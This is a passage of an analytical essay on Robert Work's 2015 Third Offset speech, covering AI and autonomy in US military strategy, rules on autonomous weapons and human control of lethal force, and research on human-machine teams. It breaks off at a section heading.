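# Robert Work's December 2015 Speech on the Third Offset Strategy

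## The speech and its argument for a third offset

On 14 December 2015, Robert O. Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave a speech in Washington on how the American military could keep its advantage over Russia and China. Work argued that the advantage it had held since the Cold War was running out, and that the next one should be based on artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, meaning machines that can carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. The Pentagon called this effort the Third Offset. An offset strategy uses better technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an opponent's strengths, instead of matching its numbers. Work counted two earlier American offsets, both against the Soviet Union, and said they had worked.

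The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held the event with the news site Defense One. CNAS calls it its Inaugural National Security Forum, while an archived Pentagon list, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Speeches*, uses the name "CNAS Defense Forum". According to the agenda in Defense One's *Watch It Again* (2015), Work gave the morning keynote at the JW Marriott Hotel, just before a session with General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff.

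Work, a retired Marine artillery colonel, was speaking among former colleagues. He had served four years as Under Secretary of the Navy before running CNAS in 2013 and 2014. There he wrote a report with Shawn Brimley, its director of studies, who also chaired the questions after the speech. *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* (Work and Brimley, 2014) warned that precision weapons were spreading to states and armed groups, and predicted that unmanned and autonomous systems would take over central roles in war. CNAS later called it the "intellectual foundation" of the third offset.

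Work became deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, in May 2014. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the new effort that November, though FitzGerald and Brimley (2014), in *Press Note*, wrote that it had been in preparation since Work's confirmation. The list of technologies also predates the December speech. In *Reagan Defense Forum*, the Department of Defense's transcript of a conversation on 7 November 2015, Work already names five building blocks, from learning machines to autonomous weapons. According to a 9 December trade report, which a user reposted in the forum thread *CSBA "Third Offset" paper*, he presented five technology areas to a London audience the day before. In the CNAS speech, Work added the case for the list: the military problems the technologies had to solve, evidence from Ukraine and Syria, a policy on what to show to rivals, and the statement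 that only humans should decide to use lethal force.

### Two great powers and a vanishing lead

Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, began with a period of about 25 years in which the United States had no military equal. He opened it on 12 May 1989, when President Bush said that containing the Soviet Union would no longer guide defence planning. He closed it with China's island-building in the South China Sea, from December 2013, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014. (The Pentagon's own news report, by Pellerin (2015), in *DoD Extends Technological, Operational Edge Into the Future*, has the period starting in 1999, which looks like a slip.)

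To explain what had changed, Work borrowed the political scientist John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power as a state that could give the dominant power a hard fight in a full-scale conventional war and whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike. The definition deliberately leaves out economic weight, political appeal and intentions, because Work was building a defence programme around what rivals could do. By this measure, he said, Russia and China were great powers or well on their way. A month earlier he had said more bluntly that the United States now faced two great powers. He called Russia resurgent, with poor long-term prospects, and China the more enduring challenge.

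The United States was losing its lead in guided munitions, which are missiles, bombs and shells that steer themselves to a target. Work explained their importance more fully in an interview with Manea (2018), *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*. Most unguided munitions miss, and they miss by more as the range grows, so an army that depends on them has to rely on numbers. A guided weapon is as accurate at its maximum range as it is close up, so a small force with guided weapons can beat a large one without them. The small force also needs a battle network, the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that find, choose and strike targets. When both sides have guided weapons and battle networks, the defender is at a disadvantage, because the attacker only has to fire more missiles than the defences can stop, and a single one that gets through may be enough.

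Work gave two causes for the erosion. Russia and China were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions, and the Pentagon, after 14 years of fighting in the Middle East, had been slow to adjust its own programme. In 1993, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's long-range strategist, had already predicted such parity.

Work derived three operational problems from this, and he thought an offset strategy should start from the hardest problems the military faces. American conventional power depends on crossing an ocean and then winning. So US forces must first break into a theatre against an opponent whose long-range missile strikes are as dense and accurate as their own. Once inside, they must fight an enemy with equally advanced weapons. And they must do both under intense cyber and electronic attack. Military planners call the first two problems anti-access and area denial (A2/AD),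 meaning weapons and tactics that keep an enemy's forces out of a region or stop them operating freely inside it.

As evidence of the first problem, Work cited Russia, which was then firing long-range conventional missiles into Syria from ships, submarines and bombers, and China, whose missile forces were rehearsing what they called counter-intervention operations. For the other problems, he pointed to eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they turned on a radio. Russian jamming brought down their drones and turned shells with proximity fuses into duds.

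### The two earlier offsets

Work wanted to prevent a war between great powers through deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail. He argued that this requires better technology, units and doctrine that can exploit it, and demonstrations that let the opponent see the result. Drawing on the strategist Lawrence Freedman, he added that a force built for denial is also the one best placed to win if deterrence fails.

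The first offset dates from the 1950s. In *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, a January 2015 speech, Work said President Eisenhower estimated that it would take 92 American and allied divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones. Neither the United States nor Europe, which was still rebuilding, could afford that many. The United States relied instead on nuclear weapons, including some small enough for the battlefield. One of these was the Davy Crockett, a football-sized warhead intended for battalion commanders.

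By the 1970s this threat was no longer credible. The Soviet Union had reached parity in strategic nuclear weapons, so using nuclear weapons on the battlefield might lead to a general nuclear war. Soviet planners had also changed their plan of attack. They would send successive waves against a single point, accept the destruction of the first two if necessary, and push fast-moving formations through the gap into NATO's rear, where the alliance would hesitate to use nuclear weapons.

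The second offset was meant to counter those waves. In 1973 the Pentagon started the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, which offered Pentagon leaders a choice between making nuclear weapons more usable, with neutron bombs for example, and building conventional weapons that almost never miss. They chose the conventional weapons. Assault Breaker, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, combined such weapons with airborne sensors. The sensors would find armoured columns far behind the front, and ballistic missiles would scatter anti-tank munitions over the columns before they reached it.

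Work's dates for this episode don't agree with each other. At CNAS he dated a big Assault Breaker demonstration to 1977 and said the Soviet General Staff conceded the point within five years. In January 2015 he had dated the demonstration, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, to 1982. The chronology he later gave Manea is the most detailed and probably the best. It lists an announcement in 1976, a large Soviet war game on the subject in 1979, and successful tests in 1982 and 1983. In 1984, by this account, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, declared that well-aimed conventional munitions could achieve roughly what tactical nuclear weapons could. If this order is right, the Soviets took the system seriously three years before anyone had shown that it worked. That somewhat helps Work's case, because deterrence depends on what the opponent expects.

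### Why AI, and why the lead would not last

For a third offset, Work needed a technology that would do what small warheads had done for the first and microprocessors for the second. He said that the Pentagon had spent 18 months looking for one. It had revived the 1973 planning programme under the same name, asked its advisory Defense Science Board about technology trends, reviewed DARPA's projects and searched its own plans for missing capabilities. The results overlapped heavily, and their recurring theme was people working with machines, which advances in AI would make possible. In November he had said that three such efforts agreed about 70 to 75 percent of the time.

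This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the studies came from inside the department or from its advisers and covered the same few problems. Work had also put autonomous systems at the centre of future war in *20YY*, months before he restarted the planning programme. He was fairly open about the uncertainty, though. He told the audience that members of the Defense Science Board believed AI was at an inflection point but could not prove it, and that the next step was to test the idea in war games, experiments and demonstrations.

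Work also warned that an American lead might not last. In the 1970s the Pentagon had picked information technologies that it knew the Soviet Union couldn't copy. "We can't make that assumption," Work said of the new competition, because commercial companies were driving AI forward and anyone could buy or imitate their work. He compared this to the years between the world wars, when every major army had access to tanks, radios and aircraft, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. Breaking Defense's *Will US Pursue 'Enhanced Human Ops?' DepSecDef Wonders* (2015) led its report with the warning. Work expected many "fast followers" in what he called a temporal competition, which he could accept as long as the United States was a "fast leader".

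Work told the audience not to count on a lasting advantage, but a few minutes later he asked for Congress's help so that the country could "maintain a lasting advantage". The two statements are consistent only if the lasting advantage is the ability to keep moving first, even as others catch up with each particular lead. Work seems to have meant this, and it is much harder for a large bureaucracy than making a single breakthrough.

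A shorter technological lead also makes secrecy harder to manage. Deterrence by denial fails if the opponent doesn't know about the capability that would defeat it, but a fast follower can start copying anything the Pentagon shows, and each disclosure does more harm when the lead is short. Work's rule was to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage". The Pentagon would decide case by case when, where and how to reveal a capability, so that rivals saw enough to doubt their chances and kept wondering what else was "behind the black curtain".

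### Did the earlier offsets work?

Work based his confidence on a history that was less tidy than he made it. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) calls the offset labels "ahistorical". The study comes from RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, and its researchers interviewed Work and many of his colleagues. Nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a first offset. Work took the idea of a series from a talk by Paul Kaminski, a leading figure in the development of stealth aircraft, who had said that the United States had used an offset strategy twice. The label fits the 1970s better. Hasik (2018) points out in *Beyond the Third Offset* that Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, did speak of an "Offset Strategy" and used the word "offset" 15 times in one annual report.

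Gentile and colleagues also raise a more important objection than the one about labels. The Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody knows whether either offset would have stopped it. The second offset's weapons performed extremely well in the 1991 war against Iraq, but against a much weaker army than the one they were designed to fight. Work could reply that deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, and that Ogarkov's conclusion shows what the Soviet command believed. That reply supports the claim that precision weapons made a Soviet attack look less promising, but it doesn't show that the Soviets would otherwise have attacked, or support Work's further suggestion that the second offset helped end the Cold War.

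Work's story of the first two offsets may not have needed to be accurate to serve his purposes. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told the RAND team that this "myth" helped him give people permission to think differently. That is a reasonable defence of the story as a management tool, but it gives outsiders no extra reason to expect a third offset to succeed.

### Does AI solve the problem Work described?

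Robert Haddick, a visiting fellow at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, replied to the speech in *Is the U.S. Military's Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?*, published in War on the Rocks. He agreed with Work about the danger and thought the Pentagon should pursue all five technologies. His main complaint was that the technologies didn't obviously address that danger. American forces fight from a few large hubs, such as air bases and aircraft carriers, which Chinese and Russian missiles are designed to destroy. The natural remedy is to disperse and fight from further away. That requires better engines, propellants, communications and cheap manufacturing at least as much as software, and Work's list was mostly software. If the plan was to keep the hubs and defend them against missile salvos, Haddick wrote, then someone had to explain how the software would produce vastly better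 missile defence.

Haddick also found no economic logic in the speech comparable to that of the earlier offsets. Nuclear weapons cost less than a huge standing army, and one precise bomb could replace a hundred or a thousand ordinary ones.

By 2018 Work had a partial answer to both points, a concept called Raid Breaker that he described to Manea. Autonomous sensors and command systems would direct cheap, very fast projectiles against incoming missiles, and an attacker would have to fire ever larger and more expensive salvos to get through. This at least connects AI to the defence of the hubs. But the concept works only if each defensive shot costs much less than the missile it stops, and Work conceded that interceptors were then far more expensive than the missiles.

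Hasik, who taught at the National Defense University, raised a different objection. The rivals' advantages were numbers and distance, and it wasn't clear to him that intelligent machines would cancel either. Swarms of drones launched from long-range aircraft might make up for being outnumbered locally, but only to a limited extent unless robot armies were permanently stationed in Eastern Europe and the western Pacific. The technology might even help China offset the United States, because American expeditions depend on ports, supply dumps, carriers and large air bases, and AI could make precision weapons deadlier against such concentrated targets.

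Both critics also challenged the choice to build a strategy on AI, which Work had conceded was open to everyone. Hasik questioned whether AI was an area of lasting American strength, since so much of the best work was commercial. Haddick's concern was deterrence. Soviet leaders had known they were behind, but he saw ample reason to wonder whether Chinese and Russian leaders believed they were behind in software. This looks like the most serious gap in the argument, because Work's strategy depends on the opponent expecting defeat, and a brief lead in a technology that the opponent is also developing may never create that expectation. Selective disclosure could help, but better software inside a battle network is probably harder to demonstrate than a missile.

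As an alternative, Hasik proposed that the United States blockade China's maritime trade from a distance, out of reach of most Chinese missiles, and wear the country down economically. This would need no technological leap, and geography would favor the United States. But it would deter China by threatening economic harm rather than by stopping an attack, which would go unopposed for some time. A government that expected to seize its objective quickly and then endure the blockade might still attack. The choice between Hasik's plan and Work's depends largely on whether the United States can still stop an attack close to China's coast at an acceptable cost, as Work assumed in the speech.

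### The charge of putting technology first

After the speech, Brimley put a more general criticism to Work: some people in the defence world thought that enthusiasts for new technology misunderstood the human nature of war and put technology first. Work answered that technology can't be separated from the units and doctrine that use it. Between the wars, the Germans had worked out how mechanisation, radio and aircraft could together make soldiers more effective, and then trained people to fight that way. The second offset, he said, only took off once the Army and the Air Force had built the AirLand Battle doctrine around its weapons. That doctrine called for striking the rear waves of a Soviet attack at the same time as the front. He found the criticism frustrating because people were central to the plan.

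This principle is hard to fault, and Haddick largely shared it: he expected new concepts and organisations to be the difficult part. But Work had no equivalent of AirLand Battle in December 2015, and two years later he told Manea that such concepts were still at a very early stage. Asked how ground troops would survive against guided munitions, he admitted that the Pentagon had studied this less than the problem of breaking into a theatre. He also recalled an earlier concept that had failed. In 1956 the Army reorganised its divisions to disperse under nuclear attack and come back together to fight, but it gave up after five years because the technology of the time couldn't support the idea.

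## The five technologies and the decision to use lethal force

In December 2015 the Pentagon still lacked new concepts for fighting, but it had a fairly specific list of technologies. Work named five "building blocks" and gave examples of each, several drawn from equipment American forces already used.

### The five components

The first of the five technologies was learning systems, programs that find patterns in large amounts of data. Work wanted them for jobs where people were too slow or had too much to read. One was to warn of covert aggression like that of the "little green men", the unmarked Russian soldiers who appeared in Crimea in 2014. Work said AI specialists were convinced that detecting such operations was only a big-data problem. The agency that analyses American satellite imagery already had a programme, Coherence Out of Chaos, to make sense of incoming data and direct analysts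 to what deserved a closer look. Another job was cyber defence, where Work thought no human operator could keep up with a determined attack.

His most concrete example came from electronic warfare. When an American jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar signal, the crew could not counter it during the flight. They reported it after landing, and engineers reproduced the signal and later developed a countermeasure. Two DARPA programmes, ARC for radars and BLADE for radio communications, were meant to find the countermeasure during the mission. This looks like a much better use of machine learning than the Crimean case, because a jammer can often detect quickly whether a response is working and, if not, try another. Covert invasions are so rare that a system has few examples to learn from, and most of its alarms would probably be false.

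The second component was human-machine collaboration, Work's term for machines that help people make better and faster decisions. He gave examples from chess and from the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine data from all around the aircraft and display the result in the pilot's helmet.

The third technology was assisted human operations, which Work compared to a car that beeps when it drifts out of its lane. Soldiers would get wearable electronics, head-up displays, combat apps and perhaps exoskeletons, and a DARPA programme aimed to automate enough of the cockpit to fly with a smaller crew. The boundary with collaboration is thin, since the F-35 helmet is also a wearable display. Work cared more about the difference between assisting people and enhancing them. He said rivals were pursuing "enhanced human operations", and "it scares the crap out of us". He did not define enhancement, though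 the contrast with wearables suggests changes to the body itself, and he gave no evidence that rivals were pursuing it. He left the question of whether the United States should follow to a later debate.

In human-machine combat teaming, the fourth component, people and unmanned systems carry out an operation together. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to work this way, and the Navy had done the same with its P-8 patrol aircraft and Triton drone. The Pentagon was also looking at large underwater drones that would release smaller ones to form a network, and at swarms of small boats. At the time, a single drone needed several operators, but Work wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm. One person can't steer every vehicle in a swarm, so the vehicles have to coordinate among themselves, and they have to do more without instructions as the swarm grows.

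The last component was a new type of networked weapon that would keep working under jamming and cyberattack. During the Cold War, engineers had hardened equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and Work said every weapon would now need similar protection against hackers. The Pentagon was already modifying one guided weapon, the Small Diameter Bomb, to find its target without GPS.

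### Seven missiles and a learning network

Work wanted all five components to share what he called a learning network, and he explained it with an example. American forces launch seven missiles at a group of enemy warships. One flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. Its sensors pick up something that isn't in its library, so it sends the observation back over the network, and a learning machine proposes a response. The mission commander approves a change, and the next seven missiles fly with new software.

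Work did not quantify the improvement, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why even a moderate one could matter. Suppose that six of the seven missiles attack while the seventh watches, and that each attacker has an independent chance $p$ of getting through. The chance that at least one hits a warship is then $1-(1-p)^6$. If the new software raises $p$ from 20 to 40 percent, this chance rises from 74 to 95 percent.

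The calculation assumes that the lesson is right. All the missiles in the next salvo carry the same new software, so one bad update would affect them all. In the worst case, a bad update would make them all miss. Even then, with the same numbers, sending the update raises the chance of a hit as long as fewer than about 23 percent of updates are bad. That leaves a lot of room for accidental errors. But a defender who knows that the missiles learn could show the scout a false defence, or break into the network and plant a false lesson. The share of bad updates would then depend on how good the defender is at deception. The defender could also change tactics again before the second salvo arrives.

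The link has to survive too. The scout must send its report before the ships shoot it down, and probably has to send it through jamming like the kind Work had described in Ukraine. A broken link does less harm than a corrupted one, because if the link breaks, the second salvo flies with the old software and still has its 74 percent.

Work said there was "a lot of skepticism" inside the Pentagon about whether it could perfect and protect such a network. He replied that it could, with careful design from the start and defences that learn, and that the network was a requirement anyway. That requirement explains why the Pentagon wanted the network, but is no reason to think it would work.

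Another difficulty is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must go through testing and evaluation again. It is hard to see how anyone could do this between two salvos. The Pentagon could perhaps test the learning process in advance and approve a range of permitted changes. But Work wanted the network for defences that nobody had seen before, and those are the most likely to need a change outside that range. The commander's approval is also a limited safeguard, because a commander can judge whether to attack again but has only minutes, and probably no way, to check whether the new software is sound.

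### Iron Dome and the word "semi-autonomous"

While describing the learning systems, Work said he strongly believed that only people should "decide when to use lethal force". He made an exception, though, for when American forces were under attack, especially at machine speed, and wanted a machine that could protect them. His example was Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. The time available for air defence keeps shrinking, so the system "essentially takes over", Work said. It calculates where each incoming missile will land and does not fire at those that will hit open ground.

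Iron Dome is a fairly easy case because it shoots at rockets, not people, and the choice Work described was not to shoot. The 2012 US directive already allowed autonomous weapons with a human supervisor to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. Work's wording was looser, since "under attack" could describe much of a war. An automatic air defence battery might also mistake an aircraft with people aboard for a missile.

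He was also inconsistent about the fifth component, which he called "semi-autonomous weapons" when he described it but "autonomous weapons" when he summed up the list a few minutes later. He may have just shortened the phrase, though his November 2015 list also ended with autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon treats autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons very differently. Under its 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on a warship chosen by a commander is semi-autonomous, while one that flies to a patch of sea and selects a warship itself is autonomous.

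Work's seven missiles are closer to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The commander chooses a group of ships, and the missiles may divide the ships among themselves. That can still count as semi-autonomous, because the directive lets the operator select a specific group of targets instead of a single one. But a software update that changes how the missiles recognise members of the group also changes what they may attack, and the commander may not notice.

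The label also determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. In general, an autonomous weapon that can kill needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, while a weapon that can only work semi-autonomously does not.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for a wider definition that would treat a whole kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a single weapon system. Work's example shows why this might be needed, since each missile could count as semi-autonomous while the network around it made most of the choices.

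### What the directive requires

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is weaker than the one Work's sentence appears to set. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 U.S. government paper that says the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. People need not control the weapon by hand, but they must make broader judgments about how, when, where and why to use it.

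So a commander who releases a weapon into an area, knowing that it will pick its own targets there, can comply with the directive. Whether that commander also meets Work's standard depends on whether "decide when to use lethal force" means deciding to launch the weapon or choosing each target, which Work did not specify. The standard permits autonomous weapons under the first reading but rules out most of them under the second.

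When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who ran its emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. Its safeguards are procedural. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from an operator.

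The effect of the senior review is hard to judge. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required it. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The deputy secretary, a post Work held in 2015, can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon has said little since 2019 about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

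### The case for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to require meaningful human control over all others. It argues that a machine can't make the judgments the law of war demands, such as whether someone is a fighter or a civilian, and that nobody can properly be held responsible for a killing that no person chose.

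In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) makes a similar argument from experience but doesn't call for a complete ban. In August 2009, Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat, where a child at the roadside may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse the sensors.

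This story supports the case for human responsibility more than the case for human judgment. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision had been Ramos's own, which no machine could meaningfully do. But a human also made the mistake, and Ramos accepts that software comparing the reports might have prevented it. Work's missile example is set at sea, where Ramos's objection is weakest.

Others object that the technology is not yet reliable enough. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. Better AI could remove this objection, but it would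 not settle who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone.

Opponents of a ban reply that the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for it, and that the law of war already applies. They also doubt that rivals would comply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Compliance would be hard to verify, because a semi-autonomous missile may differ from an autonomous one by a few lines of software that inspectors cannot see from outside.

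Verification is probably the strongest of these points. The need for fast missile defence, which Work stressed, is a weaker one, because the campaign's proposal would regulate rather than ban systems that shoot only at missiles. The dispute is about weapons that seek out and attack people, or vehicles and ships with people inside. On those weapons, a strict reading of Work's sentence puts him closer to the campaign than to his own department's directive.

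### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, in the same memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning of the risks of a rapid update and asking how the Pentagon would limit them if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The revised directive will matter to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon plans to have running by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

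Congress may write some of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, which has never been clearly defined, but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would not ban autonomous weapons. In the summer, its chances of final passage were uncertain.

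The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion over weapons. But it would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software that recommends targets without firing anything, like the learning machine in Work's example.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They asked an expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Governments would still have to turn any agreed elements into a treaty, which would bind only the states that joined it.

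After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his remark that month, but no written statement after the talks included the agreement. China said in its account, which Catherine Thorbecke describes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

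Even if both governments keep to these words, Bessent's version is less strict than Work's. A person who only switches on a weapon is involved in the decision, so a weapon that then chose its own targets could still comply.

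## Why Work preferred human-machine teams to full automation

Work held on moral grounds that only people should decide to use lethal force, but he also believed that people working with machines would fight better than machines alone. He supported this belief with a story about computer chess and a theory about authoritarian governments. In November 2015, according to the Department of Defense transcript, he had also argued that automated systems run on old data, while a thinking enemy constantly changes strategy.

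### The 2005 chess tournament

Work briefly recounted how IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and how two amateurs with three personal computers defeated a field of grandmasters and machines in 2005. He then muddled the story by starting a sentence about the machines and ending it with Kasparov combining human strategy with "the tactical acuity of a computer". A listener could easily have concluded that Kasparov had won the 2005 tournament.

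Kasparov didn't play in the "freestyle" tournament, which was held on the website Playchess.com and open to any mix of players and computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) used the phrase about "tactical acuity" to explain a different result from the same event, in which a strong player with a fairly weak laptop outclassed Hydra, a chess supercomputer. He attributed the amateurs' victory to their process. They directed their computers so well that they overcame both the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other teams' faster machines.

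The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, about a thousand points below some of the grandmasters in the field. Many people suspected that Kasparov had secretly helped them, but he denied it.

They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analysed them separately, and compared the evaluations of different chess programs. They knew from long practice which kinds of position each program evaluated poorly. In the decisive game of the final, nearly all the programs rated a quiet pawn move best, but the two played a queen move that they thought would pull their opponent's queen out of place. They won $10,000, not the $20,000 Work had mentioned in November.

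The story supports Work's claim that a team could beat a machine. It gives less support to his confidence in people as such, because the winners were much weaker players than the grandmasters they beat, but they had a good method and knew their tools well.

### How the idea became a "centaur"

Chess players call a human and a computer playing together a centaur. Work did not use the word in the CNAS speech or in the November conversation where he first told the story. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* applied it to his November remarks a few days later, with help from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who ran the future-of-war programme that Work had founded at CNAS. Scharre (2015) also used the phrase "centaur warfighting" in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a press note of 9 November. Separately, the Army's Training and Doctrine Command had recently discussed centaur chess at a conference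 as a model for a helicopter pilot who has to manage several drones.

The label spread quickly. By April 2017, Macak and Jensen were describing most of the third offset's components as forms of centaur, and the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* later credited Scharre with popularising the model.

It also made Work's idea sound more uniform than it was. In centaur chess, as Breaking Defense explained, the computer advises and the human chooses the move. Work wanted that arrangement for many decisions, but he expected machines to act alone against cyberattacks and fast missiles. Scharre went further than Work, writing in his note that human-machine teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well".

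### Does a person still improve the machine?

The claim about chess was already doubtful in 2015. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first in the main stage of that June's freestyle event. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, also by Nickel, reported that the team of Vasik and Iweta Rajlich won the finals a week later and the machine came sixth. Chess programs are now much stronger, and a person who overrules a top program will almost certainly make it play worse. Kasparov wrote that matches between people and machines were interesting for only about ten years, because computers went so quickly from too weak to too strong. Human-machine teams seem to have had a similar period slightly later.

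A short calculation shows why such a period ends. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $a$. A person overrules a share $w$ of its wrong answers and a share $r$ of its right ones. The team is then right with probability

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)w,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $w/r > a/(1-a)$. With a machine that is right 73 percent of the time, the person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct answer. At 95 percent the person must be 19 times as likely, and at 99 percent 99 times.

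Experiments outside chess fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

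The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options ($g = -0.27$). Teams gained 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing text, but there were few results for these tasks and the gain could be due to chance. Relative ability mattered more than the type of task. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better than the AI, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

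Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that showed both effects with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent. Together they scored 69 percent, lower than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its help. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the machine.

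Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models studied are probably well behind those of late 2026. Stronger models would probably make the teams' shortfall worse, since they would be better than people at more tasks.

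This is awkward for Work's argument, because much of what he called collaboration consists of decision tasks in which a person makes the final choice. People also made the final choice in more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis. His combat teaming may be more promising, because the 2026 analysis found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That arrangement resembles one in which a commander sets the mission and drones carry it out. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause.

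The right comparison also depends on what law and policy allow. If they require a person to approve an attack, the alternative to a team is a person alone, and teams clearly do better. A military could also accept somewhat worse performance for moral reasons, but it should then say that it is giving up performance to keep human control, which Work did not do.

Work's best argument that teams would perform better was the one about old data. The experiments mostly concern civilian tasks, with no enemy trying to fool the machine. A system that is right 95 percent of the time in testing might be right only half the time against an enemy who has changed tactics. At that level, an operator only has to overrule mistakes more often than correct answers to improve the result. But the operator would have to notice that the machine had become unreliable, which enemies will try to hide. The argument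 is also weaker if Work's own learning systems can adapt to the enemy during a mission.

### Too little trust and too much

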